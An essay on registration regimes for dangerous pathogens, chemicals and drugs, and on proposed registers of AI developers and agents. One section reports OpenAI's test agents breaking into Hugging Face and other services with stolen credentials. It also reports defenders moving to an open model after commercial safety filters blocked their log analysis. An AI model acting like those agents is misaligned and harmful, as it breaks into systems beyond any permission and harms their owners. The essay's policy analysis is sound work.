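Even a register with no false entries may be of little help after an attack if the law requires too few people to register. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people and killed five. All the victims had the same strain of the bacteria, Ames, which several laboratories used for research. The FBI asked the CDC's Select Agent Program for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax bacteria, particularly the Ames strain. Morse thinks the list was probably incomplete because the rules then in force covered only transfers.

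The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the Ames strain from laboratories in the United States and abroad. Some spores from the letters grew into odd-looking colonies, and geneticists developed tests for four of the mutations involved. Only eight of the FBI's samples had all four. The Justice Department traced all eight to one flask at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

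The science therefore narrowed the search to a flask but couldn't show who had used it. Investigators then checked the institute's records of who had taken material from the flask and who had been in the laboratory at night. They concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, the scientist who looked after the flask. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could bring charges, so no court tested the case. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from.

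The gap in the register probably made little difference to the result, because the institute at Fort Detrick was among the best-known anthrax laboratories in the country and the FBI would have gone there without a list. If the spores had come from an unregistered university freezer, though, investigators might never have asked for the sample they needed.

Ivins also supplied some of the evidence. According to the Justice Department, a sample he gave the FBI in April 2002 lacked the mutations, although the flask had them. He had sent an earlier sample in February, which the FBI threw away because he hadn't prepared it as instructed. The February sample could still be tested years later because a scientist in Arizona had kept a duplicate, which was positive for all four mutations.

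### How OpenAI learned that the attackers were its own

Hugging Face learned within days who had attacked it in July 2026. Fortune (2026) dates the attack from 9 to 13 July. The company's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, detected the break-in, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff then had to work through a log of more than 17,000 actions. Safety filters on commercial AI models blocked their requests because the filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so staff used an open model on the company's own computers, which did the job in hours rather than the usual days.

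On 16 July Hugging Face announced the break-in and reported it to the police. It could describe the attack and say that AI agents had carried it out, but it didn't know who was running them or which model they used.

At first, OpenAI's staff didn't know whose AI agents were behind the attack either. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask about the attack. On 19 July it identified an intrusion into its own systems and began cancelling the credentials involved. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials that its investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. From that reply, OpenAI's staff realised that they were investigating the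 same attack and that the agents were theirs.

OpenAI announced this on 21 July. The match had come 11 days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Both companies had kept a record of the same stolen credentials, which served the same purpose as the mutations in 2001. Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI says the rogue agent that hacked Hugging Face also breached other services* that OpenAI's inquiry found more victims, so Hugging Face's careful records may have helped those victims too.

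A company more worried about lawsuits could have made the same match on 20 July and kept quiet. The police might have found the link eventually, but no public evidence shows that they were close to finding it.

Part of the software involved in the attack had been set up outside both companies under a misleading name, CyberGym, which belongs to a known security-testing project. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face corrected its account on 30 July because an unknown third party had set up that software and chosen the name. A register that accepts names without checking them could similarly send investigators after the wrong people.

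#### Would a register have helped?

A list of frontier developers with contact details, like New York's, would have let Hugging Face phone every company on it in an afternoon. But on 16 July, OpenAI's contact would have replied in good faith that the company knew nothing about the incident. Hugging Face needed someone at OpenAI to search the company's logs, and being on a contact list wouldn't have obliged OpenAI to do that.

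A register of AI agents would probably have done even less. The attackers were models in an internal test, which wouldn't have needed an identifier for dealing with outsiders, and agents using stolen credentials wouldn't have presented one anyway. Warner cited the breach when introducing the AI AGENT Act, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks it highlights the relevance of registering with the FTC. But OpenAI could have been registered under that bill for its shopping assistant, and Hugging Face would still have learned nothing about the test from the entry.

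A register could have saved about three days if it had required every listed developer to check its logs within 24 hours whenever a victim published the traces of an attack. Hugging Face would have sent the stolen credentials, in confidence, to the office that keeps the register, and OpenAI might have found them on 17 July. The duty could save much more time with a developer that isn't already looking. A false answer to an official request would also be an offence, which prosecutors could prove from the logs.

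### Forms, keys, logs and look-ups

GAO's results show the risk of taking applicants at their word, as the FTC could at first under Warner's draft. Checking applicants against the official list of companies wouldn't help much, because the companies GAO used in 2007 really were incorporated. An examiner would have to ask for evidence that is harder to invent, such as existing customers or a working product, and talk to the people named on the form.

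In the register's first year, GAO could test how much this matters by submitting applications for 40 invented providers, half through self-attestation and half through a process that includes an interview. If most of the self-attested companies got in and few of the others did, the FTC should interview providers before giving them access to anyone's accounts. If interviews caught hardly any of the invented providers, they would only delay honest start-ups.

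Cryptographic keys would fix the weakness that GAO exploited most easily. Software that checks a credential's signature would detect any change to it, so nobody could raise a $500 limit to $50,000 the way GAO altered the limit on its licence. GAO's suppliers could have checked with the regulator but were not required to, so the check should run automatically before each sale. A company could still get a genuine credential by lying in its application for a key, so most of the money for checking should go to vetting applicants when keys are issued.

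Testers could measure both weaknesses. They could present credentials with altered limits to 100 shops that had agreed to unannounced tests, and count how many accepted them. They could also apply for keys in the names of invented companies, after telling the issuers' regulators but not the issuers' clerks. If shops rejected nearly all the altered credentials but issuers approved a third of the invented companies, regulators would know to inspect the issuers rather than the shops.

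Logs matter most after harm, and the anthrax inquiry is a reason not to leave them entirely with the people they might incriminate. Instead of giving its full logs to a government, a developer could deposit a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's log with an outside body. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the contents but would show later if somebody had changed them. It wouldn't help if the developer never recorded the action, so the rules would also have to specify what to record and how long to keep it. OpenAI needed records that were only days old, but the FBI was still relying on a 2002 sample years later.

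Regulators could test logs with drills. A volunteer developer would send a harmless AI agent to a website, with the site owner's consent, and the owner would pass the traces it left to the registrar. Every developer on the list would then search its logs without being told whether the AI agent was its own. Twenty drills would show how many hours it takes to find the right developer and how often that developer misses its own AI agent. If the right developer usually took weeks or missed its own AI agent, the duty to search would do little good until logging improved.

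Rules on who may look up an entry are harder to get right, because easy access helps both victims and snoops. In 2001 the FBI could simply ask the CDC. Under Hadfield and colleagues' design, the owner of the camera shop would need a court order to turn a pseudonymous identifier into a name. For small losses, the registry could first try something cheaper, forwarding the shop's complaint to the principal without revealing the principal's identity. It would go to the escrow holder only if nobody replied within, say, 14 days. Many refund disputes are mistakes, and an honest principal would probably answer.

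A registry could test this with 100 mock complaints, half from testers with a realistic loss and half from impostors with no loss, who would pose as a jealous former partner or a business rival. It would record how many days each genuine claimant took to reach a responsible person, how much money that cost, and how many impostors got a name. If genuine claimants took six months, the register would be useless to small shops. If even two or three of the 50 impostors got a name, people at risk from stalkers would have good reason not to register.

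## What registration costs and whether it drives research away

Honest people may avoid a register too. Scientists who work with dangerous pathogens complain about the money and time the rules take, and some have given up the work. The Select Agent Program is the best place to measure these losses, because officials estimated the cost before the rules began and researchers later compared publications from before and after.

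### What officials expected and what laboratories paid

The government's notice of the rules in the Federal Register (2002) estimated that first-year spending would range from $23,400 for a small company with a high-containment laboratory to $730,400 for a medium-sized university. Universities let almost 40 people handle select agents on average, compared with about 12 at a company, and their security varied more. Spread over 20 years, the whole scheme would cost an estimated $41 million a year.

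Very little of that cost came from registration itself. An application covering one lead researcher and one select agent would take 3 hours and 45 minutes, plus 45 minutes for each extra researcher or select agent. Officials expected all the forms and records, including those for transfers and accidents, to take 30,777 hours a year nationwide. At $100 an hour, that is about $3.1 million, or less than 8% of the total. Over 60% of the cost came from restricting access, writing and carrying out security and safety plans, and getting existing staff checked.

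Safety experts had predicted that 200 to 250 laboratories would be involved, but a government count found 1,653 with listed material, according to Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents*. Officials expected 817 of them to register with the health department. Most of the rest had only agricultural pathogens or did only diagnostic work.

The official estimate assumed that most laboratories already had good safety practices and wouldn't need to change much, but later rules required more. *Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, a 2018 study by Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues for the U.S. Air Force Academy, describes what laboratory staff and companies said about the changes made in 2012 and 2017. The 2012 rules required three physical barriers around Tier 1 select agents instead of two, along with an intrusion alarm and security staff or police who could arrive within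 15 minutes. Laboratories found that maintaining the equipment cost about as much as buying it. Checking and assessing each person with access to Tier 1 material could cost over $2,000.

Public laboratories had the most trouble. The average American veterinary diagnostic laboratory is about 40 years old, and its staff often share rooms. A university can give its plague researchers their own room and check only them, but a shared laboratory would have to check nearly everyone.

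Even a rule about records can create laboratory work. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that its laboratories had been sending out live anthrax samples they believed were dead. Since 2017, registered laboratories have had to show that their own method of killing a select agent works. The rule doesn't explicitly require them to repeat old experiments, but in practice they had to, so that they would have data to show inspectors.

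Drug companies often avoid these costs by hiring specialist firms to do experiments with select agents. The firms then raise their fees, and the government usually pays because it funds most of this research. Unless Congress raises the budget, any extra spending on fences and guards reduces the money left for experiments.

### Delay and fear

FBI clearance takes one to a few months for an American citizen, according to Berger and colleagues, and can take much longer for a foreigner. Until then, a new employee can enter the laboratory only with an escort and can contribute little or nothing to the research. Grants keep running while the laboratory waits. Some laboratories have stopped hiring foreigners because of the delay. One university veterinary laboratory decided not to register partly because it often hired the spouses of foreign students as technicians.

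Early on, scientists suggested that anyone who had waited more than ten working days for the security check should be allowed to work under a cleared colleague's supervision. Officials refused, explaining in the Federal Register (2005) that the law allowed no access before the check was complete. They did agree to stop requiring researchers to report every change to an experimental protocol, and to let a university cover several buildings with one certificate if its Responsible Official could manage them all.

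Some of the longest delays have causes other than registration. In *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's infectious disease institute, said that getting into the highest-security laboratory took about a month in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to enter the next level down for training. But that wait included psychological and medical tests, and Hensley said the Army enforced its own rules beyond the federal ones. The Defense Department is one of several agencies that added stricter programs, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*. Hensley's experience therefore isn't a fair measure of how registration affects a civilian laboratory.

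In a survey cited by Morse, 93.4% of investigators accepted that the government should control these pathogens, and they rated the FBI check as the most effective part of the rules. But many feared that breaking a rule by accident would damage their careers. In an earlier survey, from 2004 and 2005, about 40% said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and over 20% said the rules were affecting their collaborations. These surveys probably understate the discontent, because scientists who left the field were unlikely to answer.

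The fear had some basis. Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept anthrax samples that should have been destroyed, and faced prison and large fines, according to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*. In 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials of plague bacteria missing, and the FBI soon arrested him. The jury acquitted him of most of the charges about the bacteria but convicted him of improperly shipping some samples to Tanzania and of dozens of financial offences. The judge sentenced him to two years in prison.

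A scientist who read about Butler might well have decided to study something else because of the penalties and the way prosecutors used them. A register with small fines and an amnesty for honest mistakes wouldn't have frightened anyone in the same way.

### Papers per million dollars

The most cited evidence that the rules harmed research is a 2010 paper by Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University. It compared American research on three organisms before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. Two of them, the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus, are select agents. The third, *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, is a common cause of hospital infections and isn't on the list. It served as a control because a general rise in research costs should affect work on it too.

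The researchers searched the scientific literature for papers on each organism and removed those that the rules wouldn't affect, such as review articles. They counted papers and authors each year and recorded which institutions wrote papers together. They took research funding figures from two databases, one kept by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and one by the RAND Corporation, and divided the number of papers by the funding. They interviewed scientists by phone to see whether the results matched the scientists' experience.

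The table shows the number of papers per million dollars, as Morse reports them, and the cost per paper that follows from them.

| Organism | On the list? | Papers per $1 million, before 2002 | After 2002 | Cost per paper, before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | Yes | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
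| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues concluded that research on select agents had become about two to five times more expensive, and reporters repeated this. But that range matches the increases for anthrax and Ebola before adjusting for the control, *Klebsiella*, which researchers could study without registering. A *Klebsiella* paper also cost 1.5 times as much as before. Dividing by 1.5 leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and only 1.5 times for Ebola.

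These numbers are also all rounded. The "3" for anthrax could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5. Allowing for rounding in all the figures, the net increase for anthrax could be as low as 2.9 times or as high as 4.8.

The sources disagree about the control, *Klebsiella*. Graber, in *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, a Scientific American podcast, says its figures stayed the same. If that were right, there would be nothing to subtract and the full increases would stand. Morse's review is the better source because it gives actual numbers and discusses the method, though Morse worked for the agency that runs the Select Agent Program and so had some interest in a smaller effect.

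#### More research, but more expensive

Spending and publications both rose after 2002. Dias and colleagues found that the number of papers on anthrax and Ebola increased markedly, which one wouldn't expect if the rules had driven research away. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) lists other harms that critics predicted but that didn't occur. There was no mass departure of American scientists, and no small group of big institutions took control of the field. The Army, which might have become more secretive, worked with outsiders more than before.

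New scientists entered the field but many soon left, which didn't happen in *Klebsiella* research. Some may have been tired of the paperwork. Morse suggests that others were graduate students who finished their degrees and moved on, which would be normal in a field that had just hired a lot of students.

Collaboration with foreign researchers grew for Ebola but shrank for part of anthrax research. Oddly, the decline was in the work the rules burden least, which didn't involve live, dangerous bacteria. Perhaps American laboratories stopped sending out even harmless samples as a precaution, or perhaps the cause had nothing to do with the rules. Casman, who led the study, blamed the laws. Hensley found that foreign laboratories hesitated to share virus samples and had spent nine months trying to get one from Germany, but by then other countries had passed strict laws of their own.

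#### Why the cost might have risen anyway

The government sharply increased funding for anthrax research after the anthrax letters of 2001. When a budget grows that quickly, some of the money goes to new buildings and to training people who haven't published yet. Officials also wanted vaccines and drugs, and a vaccine trial in monkeys can cost millions of dollars and produce a single paper. Papers per dollar would have fallen in those years even without a registration requirement.

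Comparison with *Klebsiella* doesn't correct for this, because *Klebsiella* had no comparable boom and scientists can study it in an ordinary laboratory. The comparison can correct only for changes that affected all microbiology, such as universities expecting researchers to pay more of their own salaries from grants. Morse also points out that the study didn't account for the cost of buying laboratory animals or keeping them in high-containment rooms.

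The same law covered Ebola and anthrax, but the net increase was much larger for anthrax, which was used in the attack and received a large share of the new spending. This difference is a reason to doubt that the rules explain most of the increase. But Ebola laboratories already worked under the strictest safety conditions before 2002, so the new rules may have changed less for them. Both explanations fit the difference, and the study can't separate their effects.

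Casman's interviews are better evidence that the rules wasted money. Some researchers said that paperwork doubled the time their work took, and that research money was paying for guards, cameras and walls. They had to record exact volumes even when moving drops of a virus between containers inside one laboratory. Martin Hugh-Jones, an anthrax specialist at Louisiana State University, said it was "grossly impossible to do meaningful research". He was clearly exaggerating, since the field's output was rising, but the complaint about measuring drops is specific enough to believe. Officials could drop that requirement and still keep the register.

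The new money may also have displaced other research. In 2005, more than 750 microbiologists signed an open letter complaining that the growth of biodefence research had forced deep cuts in NIH grants for basic research, the journalist John Dudley Miller reported in *The Scientist*. The director of the NIH institute that awards many of those grants called the figures misleading. If the microbiologists were right, the anthrax letters of 2001 harmed basic microbiology by shifting funding, apart from any effect of registration.

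### Laboratories that gave up, and collections that disappeared

At the end of 2012 the program had over 400 registered organisations and more than 13,000 people with clearance, according to Morse. By the end of 2024 the number of organisations had fallen by over 40%, to 230, and the number of people by about a third, to 8,902. Some no longer needed to register because officials had taken several pathogens off the list, and others chose to leave. Berger and colleagues heard that many laboratories let their registrations lapse after the 2005 rules, and that more did so after 2012, when officials tightened security for Tier 1 and added the SARS virus to the list. Major reasons included staff checks, growing paperwork and the cost of security.

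Having fewer laboratories that hold plague isn't necessarily a loss. Ten secure laboratories are better protected against theft than thirty poorly guarded ones, and a drug company that closes its own laboratory can still get its experiments done by hiring a specialist firm. The loss is clearer when a state public health laboratory stops working with a pathogen, because when an outbreak begins, the state has fewer people who have practised handling it. Several universities have also cut programs for visiting scientists, who had brought new techniques and learned to work in high containment.

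Berger and colleagues spoke to a limited number of people to list the kinds of cost that a later study should count, but didn't try to measure them. Their evidence shows that some laboratories leave because of the rules, but not how many, or how much research went with them. The trend is also hard to reverse, because officials publish no criteria for taking a select agent off the list or out of Tier 1, according to *Trimming tiers*, a 2025 paper. Tier 1 has changed only twice since its creation, both times by adding agents.

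#### Emptying the freezer

The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that many curators destroyed their collections of microbes to avoid registering them. Morse doubts this because nobody knows how many collections would have been lost anyway for lack of money, and because program staff worked to find new homes for collections that laboratories no longer wanted.

The best-known case happened before there was a register. In October 2001, Iowa State University destroyed an anthrax collection that its scientists had built up over seven decades, after the FBI said it had no objection. News reports had linked the strain in the anthrax letters to Iowa, and the university was paying for guards. Fear and the price of security led it to destroy the collection two weeks before the PATRIOT Act became law.

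The rules do lead to some samples being destroyed, though, because unregistered diagnostic laboratories have seven days to transfer or destroy any select agent they find. Scientists objected that investigators might need those samples to trace a later attack, and a spare copy of a sample did matter in the anthrax inquiry. In 2005 officials allowed laboratories to keep a sample when public health requires it, but left the seven-day limit in place for everything else.

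### France, shellfish poison and psychedelics

France requires more permissions than the United States. Its medicines agency, ANSM, must authorise each kind of operation with a listed pathogen, including holding, using and transferring it. In 2014 the Institut Pasteur in Paris announced that it couldn't account for 2,349 tubes containing fragments of the SARS virus. Experts judged that the fragments couldn't infect anyone. Strict accounting helped the institute discover the gap, but the institute and the agency then spent time on tubes that were no danger to the public.

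American chemical companies have a much easier time under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Commerce Department has estimated that a declaration takes about 2.5 hours for Schedule 3 chemicals, 5.3 hours for ordinary organic chemicals and 11.9 hours for Schedule 2. A plant manager can complete one in a day or two. Inspections take longer, but most sites go years without one, so the average burden is low.

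The convention caused more trouble for laboratories that use saxitoxin, a poison that some algae produce and shellfish accumulate. Laboratories need small amounts of it for medical work and to test whether shellfish are safe to eat. Because saxitoxin is a Schedule 1 chemical, the original treaty required a country to give 30 days' notice before sending any of it to another country, which made no sense for a few milligrams in a test kit. Nobody had meant to burden food testers, but fixing the rule took a formal amendment. Members made the change in 1999, two and a half years after the treaty took effect, and a country can now give notice at the time of shipment if it sends 5 milligrams or less of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic use.

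Critics who argue that registration drives research away often cite illegal drugs. In the United States, scientists who want to study a Schedule I drug such as LSD or psilocybin need a separate registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration, approval of their research plan and secure storage. (This schedule is unrelated to those in the chemical weapons treaty.) Nora Volkow, who then directed the National Institute on Drug Abuse, told Congress that researchers reported waiting more than a year for a new registration.

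Research on psychedelic drugs nearly stopped in the 1970s, after Congress put them in Schedule I, and many scientists blame the law. Registration did make the work slow and expensive, but it can't have been the only obstacle, because research revived from the 1990s onwards while the drugs were still in Schedule I. Scientists also lost funding and respectability in the 1970s and later regained some of both. In 2025 Congress eased the process while keeping the list. Some researchers who already hold a registration may now start work on another Schedule I drug 30 days after giving notice, which removes most of the wait.

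In all these cases, filling in a form takes hours, and waiting for permission takes months. The chemical companies file a form without waiting for permission, and they have few complaints about the effect on research. The pathogen and drug researchers have to file forms, wait for permission, and follow security rules, and they also face the threat of prison. They complain a great deal. Permission, security rules and penalties therefore probably cause most of the harm to research.

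### Who would pay in AI

For the largest developers, the cost of registering is trivial. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies that train the largest models or own the largest computing clusters to report to it every three months. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total. That is about 330 hours per company, or roughly $67,000 at $200 an hour. The proposal never took effect.

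The threshold for models was 10^26 operations. Nvidia's widely used H100 chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so such a model would need almost 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. Newer chips do the work for less, but the reports would still cost well under 1% of a training run, too little for any company to abandon a model over.

The European Commission's estimates for high-risk systems are higher. In 2021 it expected the requirements of its proposed AI Act to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's value. Nearly all of it would pay for work such as documentation, testing and human oversight, and very little for the entry in the public database. The American estimate for pathogens has a similar split.

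#### Universities and safety researchers

Academics seldom train models with anywhere near 10^26 operations, so current laws hardly affect them. Registration would burden them if lawmakers lowered the threshold a lot, or if a law covered everyone with access to a powerful model's files.

Suppose the government treated a powerful model like a Tier 1 pathogen, and ten researchers had a two-year grant to study whether the model will deceive its users. Checking everyone at $2,000 each would cost $20,000. If clearance took six months and nobody could work in the meantime, the group would lose five years of staff time. At $100,000 a year, that is $500,000, or 25 times the cost of the checks. In practice they would do some work while they waited, probably with a weaker model, but the developer might replace the model they meant to study before they got access.

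Casadevall and Relman worried that controls on pathogens would slow work on vaccines and drugs, leaving the country more exposed to attacks and natural epidemics. AI safety researchers are in the same position as vaccine scientists, because they have to handle dangerous models to find out how the models fail. A rule that kept out thieves but also half of these researchers could make the public less safe.

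AI researchers can also escape national rules more easily than plague researchers can. A plague researcher who is tired of American rules needs a high-containment laboratory in another country, while an AI researcher can download a foreign open model in an afternoon and keep working at the same desk. The research would continue, but the register would record less and less of it.

#### People who publish models, and people who run AI agents

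A developer that publishes a model's files could register itself as easily as any other company of its size, but registering everyone who downloads the model would be a much larger burden. If 100,000 people each spent 3 hours and 45 minutes on a form, the time officials expected laboratories to need, they would spend 375,000 hours in total, or almost 190 years of full-time work. Many would skip the form, and some developers would stop publishing models for fear of being blamed. University laboratories and start-ups that can't afford to train their own models would suffer most.

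People who run their own AI agents would probably accept a register as simple and inexpensive as the one for recreational drones. The Federal Aviation Administration charges $5 for three years, and one registration covers all of a person's drones. Under Warner's draft, though, a hobbyist whose agent orders groceries would also take on a provider's duties, such as keeping real-time records. Registering would take minutes, but those duties could take more time than the agent saves.

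Mistakes in a register could also cost people money. If platforms must refuse unregistered AI agents and the official database is wrong one time in a thousand, a platform that gets a million requests a day from registered agents would wrongly refuse 1,000 of them. A shopper would lose a few minutes, but a small business that depends on an AI agent to sell its goods could lose a day's income. Estimates of compliance costs usually leave out these losses because they don't fall on the company that fills in the form.

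### Separating the register from everything else

Dias and colleagues had to use two organisms that came under all the rules at nearly the same time as the funding boom. The 2012 revision offers a better comparison because none of its changes came with a large increase in funding. Officials left the status of some pathogens unchanged, tightened security for those in Tier 1, and removed others from the list, including the fungus that causes valley fever and the bacterium that causes Rocky Mountain spotted fever.

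A researcher could follow papers and grants for all three groups from 2007 to 2019, stopping before the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted microbiology budgets. The study would need unlisted organisms as controls, preferably several. It should match each paper to the grant that paid for it, because papers often appear years after the grant, and it should separate animal trials from laboratory work. If output per dollar fell only for Tier 1, the cause would be the extra security. If it rose for the pathogens that left the list, the older rules for the whole list had been holding research back. If it changed in all three groups as it did in the controls, the boom and vaccine research probably caused most of the increase that Dias and colleagues found.

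Published papers don't show the projects that nobody started. To find those, a researcher could survey scientists who won a grant on a listed pathogen before 2012 but none afterwards, and ask why they stopped. Two hundred answers would be enough to see whether most blamed the rules, the money or a change of interest.

France could provide a further check. It tightened its rules around 2010 without an anthrax attack or a spending boom like those in the United States, so a later fall in French papers per euro would be harder to attribute to a surge in funding.

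For AI, an experiment could measure the effects of registration without waiting for a historical comparison. A public body that funds AI safety research could randomly assign 300 new projects that need access to a powerful model to three groups. Researchers in the first group would start immediately, those in the second would first register their names, institutions and purpose, and those in the third would also pass a background check and work only on secured computers. After 18 months, the funder would count how many projects had finished, how many had changed their subject to avoid the rules, and how long each had waited to begin.

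If the projects that only had to register did about as well as those with no rules, the fear that a register will drive researchers away would seem exaggerated. If they did clearly worse, a short form would be hindering research more than its supporters think, perhaps because people dislike being on a government list. If the projects with background checks did much worse than those that only had to register, lawmakers should save the checks for models whose theft could be catastrophic. The experiment couldn't show how hobbyists or open-weight developers would react, since neither usually applies for grants. For them, the best evidence would come from counting the new models and AI agents people publish in the year before and the year after a register opens, in places with and without the law.

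## What counts as one thing to register

Anyone counting the AI agents published before and after a register opens must first decide what one AI agent is. Every register needs a unit, meaning the thing that gets an entry, and a boundary, meaning the rule for which units must have one. In the Select Agent Program, the unit is an organisation at one location, and the boundary is a list of pathogens and toxins. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the unit is a plant site, and the boundary depends on which chemicals the plant handles and in what quantities. The boundaries have caused a lot of trouble, but the units have caused little, because a laboratory stays where it is and nobody can copy it.

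### A list of names

The first American list, in 1997, had 42 entries. Morse explains that a committee started from the list kept by the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate their export controls. It considered whether anyone had turned a pathogen into a weapon, how small a dose infects people, how easily it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. After 2002 the USDA added diseases of animals and plants, giving most weight to economic damage and trade. By 2011 the list had 82 entries.

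A list of names lets a laboratory check whether it must register what it holds, but one name can cover things that differ greatly in danger. Monkeypox virus has two main branches, and officials have exempted the milder one since 2012. Common tests can't distinguish them, so a laboratory that finds the virus without knowing its branch must treat it as a select agent. Officials considered listing only the dangerous branch but kept the old entry in their final rule, *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024). A narrower entry would have been more accurate, but of little use to a hospital that couldn't tell which branch it had.

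Under the 2005 rules, laboratories had to protect every agent on the list in the same way, whether it was Ebola virus or a bacterium that seldom kills. In 2009 a federal advisory board on biosecurity recommended shortening the list or dividing it by risk. Morse records an argument for dividing it. Many select agents live in soil or animals, where someone with modest training could collect them. Guarding laboratory stocks of these agents therefore achieves much less than guarding stocks of smallpox, which no longer exists in nature.

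President Obama acted on the advice in *Executive Order 13546* (2010), which cited concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage research. He gave the two departments 18 months to identify the select agents most able to cause mass casualties or economic devastation, and told them to consider shortening the list. An expert panel scored all 82 entries against 20 criteria, according to OHS Online (2011), and 13 ended up in Tier 1. Laboratories that worked with those 13 got stricter rules, while the others got little relief unless officials took their pathogen off the list.

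### Getting off the list

When the health department reviews the list, it must by law consider a pathogen's effect on health, how contagious it is, whether treatments exist, and anything else the department thinks appropriate. The CDC divides these into 15 factors, such as the fatality rate and how long the pathogen survives in the air. Officials publish the factors but not a score at which a pathogen is removed, so critics who complain that there are no published criteria for removal are only partly right.

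A published score might make decisions more predictable. In *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*, Pillai, Fruetel and colleagues (2022) tested whether one would work. They scored more than 70 listed and unlisted pathogens from 0 to 10 on each of 15 criteria, and plotted the ease of an attack against the severity of its consequences. Then they tried thousands of ways of weighting the criteria, discarding any that classed an imaginary harmless germ as a select agent.

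The scores mostly agreed with the official list, but some pathogens were close to the cutoff wherever the researchers set it. Ten of the 13 experts who advised on the weights ranked the fatality rate first, while the other three ranked it around ninth on average. A formula would show everyone how officials had decided, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

Taking an agent off the list can be slow even when almost all commenters support it. In March 2020 the CDC asked whether to drop three species of *Brucella*, the kind of bacterium that infected the Texas A&M worker. Of 335 comments, 325 supported dropping at least one. In its 2024 proposal the CDC explained that brucellosis kills only 1–2% of untreated patients, responds to antibiotics and rarely passes between people. The three species came off the list in January 2025, almost five years after the CDC asked for comments.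 On the same day, officials removed two other entries, one animal disease and one plant disease, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Changes to the Select Agent and Toxin List* (2024).

One commenter had wanted to keep *Brucella* on the list because it is the infection that clinical laboratories most often report among their staff, and feared that hospitals would stop reporting exposures. If many of the people exposed at unregistered laboratories in 2024 had handled *Brucella*, the program's next accident totals will fall even if no laboratory has become safer.

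Officials tend to err on the side of strictness. They moved Nipah virus into Tier 1 although nine of ten commenters objected. The change added little burden because every laboratory registered for Nipah already held something else in Tier 1. Officials also left the bacteria that cause botulism in Tier 1, while conceding that the bacteria don't meet the standard, because the toxin they make belongs there and separate rules for the two would have confused laboratories and inspectors. Congress has pushed for less strictness on animal and plant diseases. According to a notice in the Federal Register, since 2018 the USDA has had to weigh whether listing a pathogen would harm research on the disease by more than the risk justifies.

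### DNA in pieces and unlisted nerve agents

A list of names is also a poor guide when somebody can buy a pathogen in parts. American rules cover genetic material that could produce an infectious select agent virus, but generally not shorter stretches of it. A buyer could order fragments that look harmless separately and join them later. In 2006 a *Guardian* journalist had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a private address. Berman's *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) reports that researchers at MIT showed in 2024 how easily a buyer could get fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. AI design tools can also produce dangerous sequences that aren't on any list.

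In most countries, DNA suppliers can choose whether to screen orders. A strict screen might flag any match of 50 letters of genetic code, which would catch more dangerous orders but also more innocent ones. In the 2024 review, one commenter asked officials to consider controlling partial sequences, and another wanted them to abandon the list-based approach. Officials made neither change, but they promised to study the risk of synthesis and told the second commenter that the law requires them to keep a list.

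The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids part of this problem by describing chemical structures instead of naming single substances. The entry that covers sarin also covers its close relatives. Whether a plant must be declared also depends on how much it makes. A country must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of phosgene a year, but for BZ, a drug that incapacitates people, the threshold is one kilogram.

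The Novichok nerve agents didn't fit any of the structures in Schedule 1. The Soviet chemist Vil Mirzayanov had revealed the programme in the early 1990s and published formulas in a 2008 book, but governments had a reason to hesitate, because an official entry would have told poisoners which formulas were real. After the attack in Salisbury in March 2018, members agreed on additions in November 2019, the first changes ever made to the schedules, and these took effect in June 2020. Epibatidine, the frog toxin that five European governments blamed for Alexei Navalny's poisoning, wasn't on the schedules either.

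The gap did less harm than it might have, because the treaty forbids using any toxic chemical as a weapon, scheduled or not. The schedules mainly determine what countries must declare and what inspectors may visit. Lawmakers could similarly set a precise threshold for routine AI paperwork and a broad duty for dangerous models that fall below it. The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach, allowing the Commission to designate a model as a systemic risk even if its developer used less compute than the threshold.

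### Drawing the line by compute

Nobody can list dangerous AI models before developers build them, so lawmakers have set thresholds by quantity instead. American officials already do this for toxins. In 2025, after modelling how much of one toxin an attacker would need, they raised the amount a laboratory may hold without registering from 100 to 200 milligrams.

For AI, the quantity is training compute. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and only a few companies can afford large amounts of it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls compute a proxy for capabilities and risks, and argues that a rule based on it burdens few companies.

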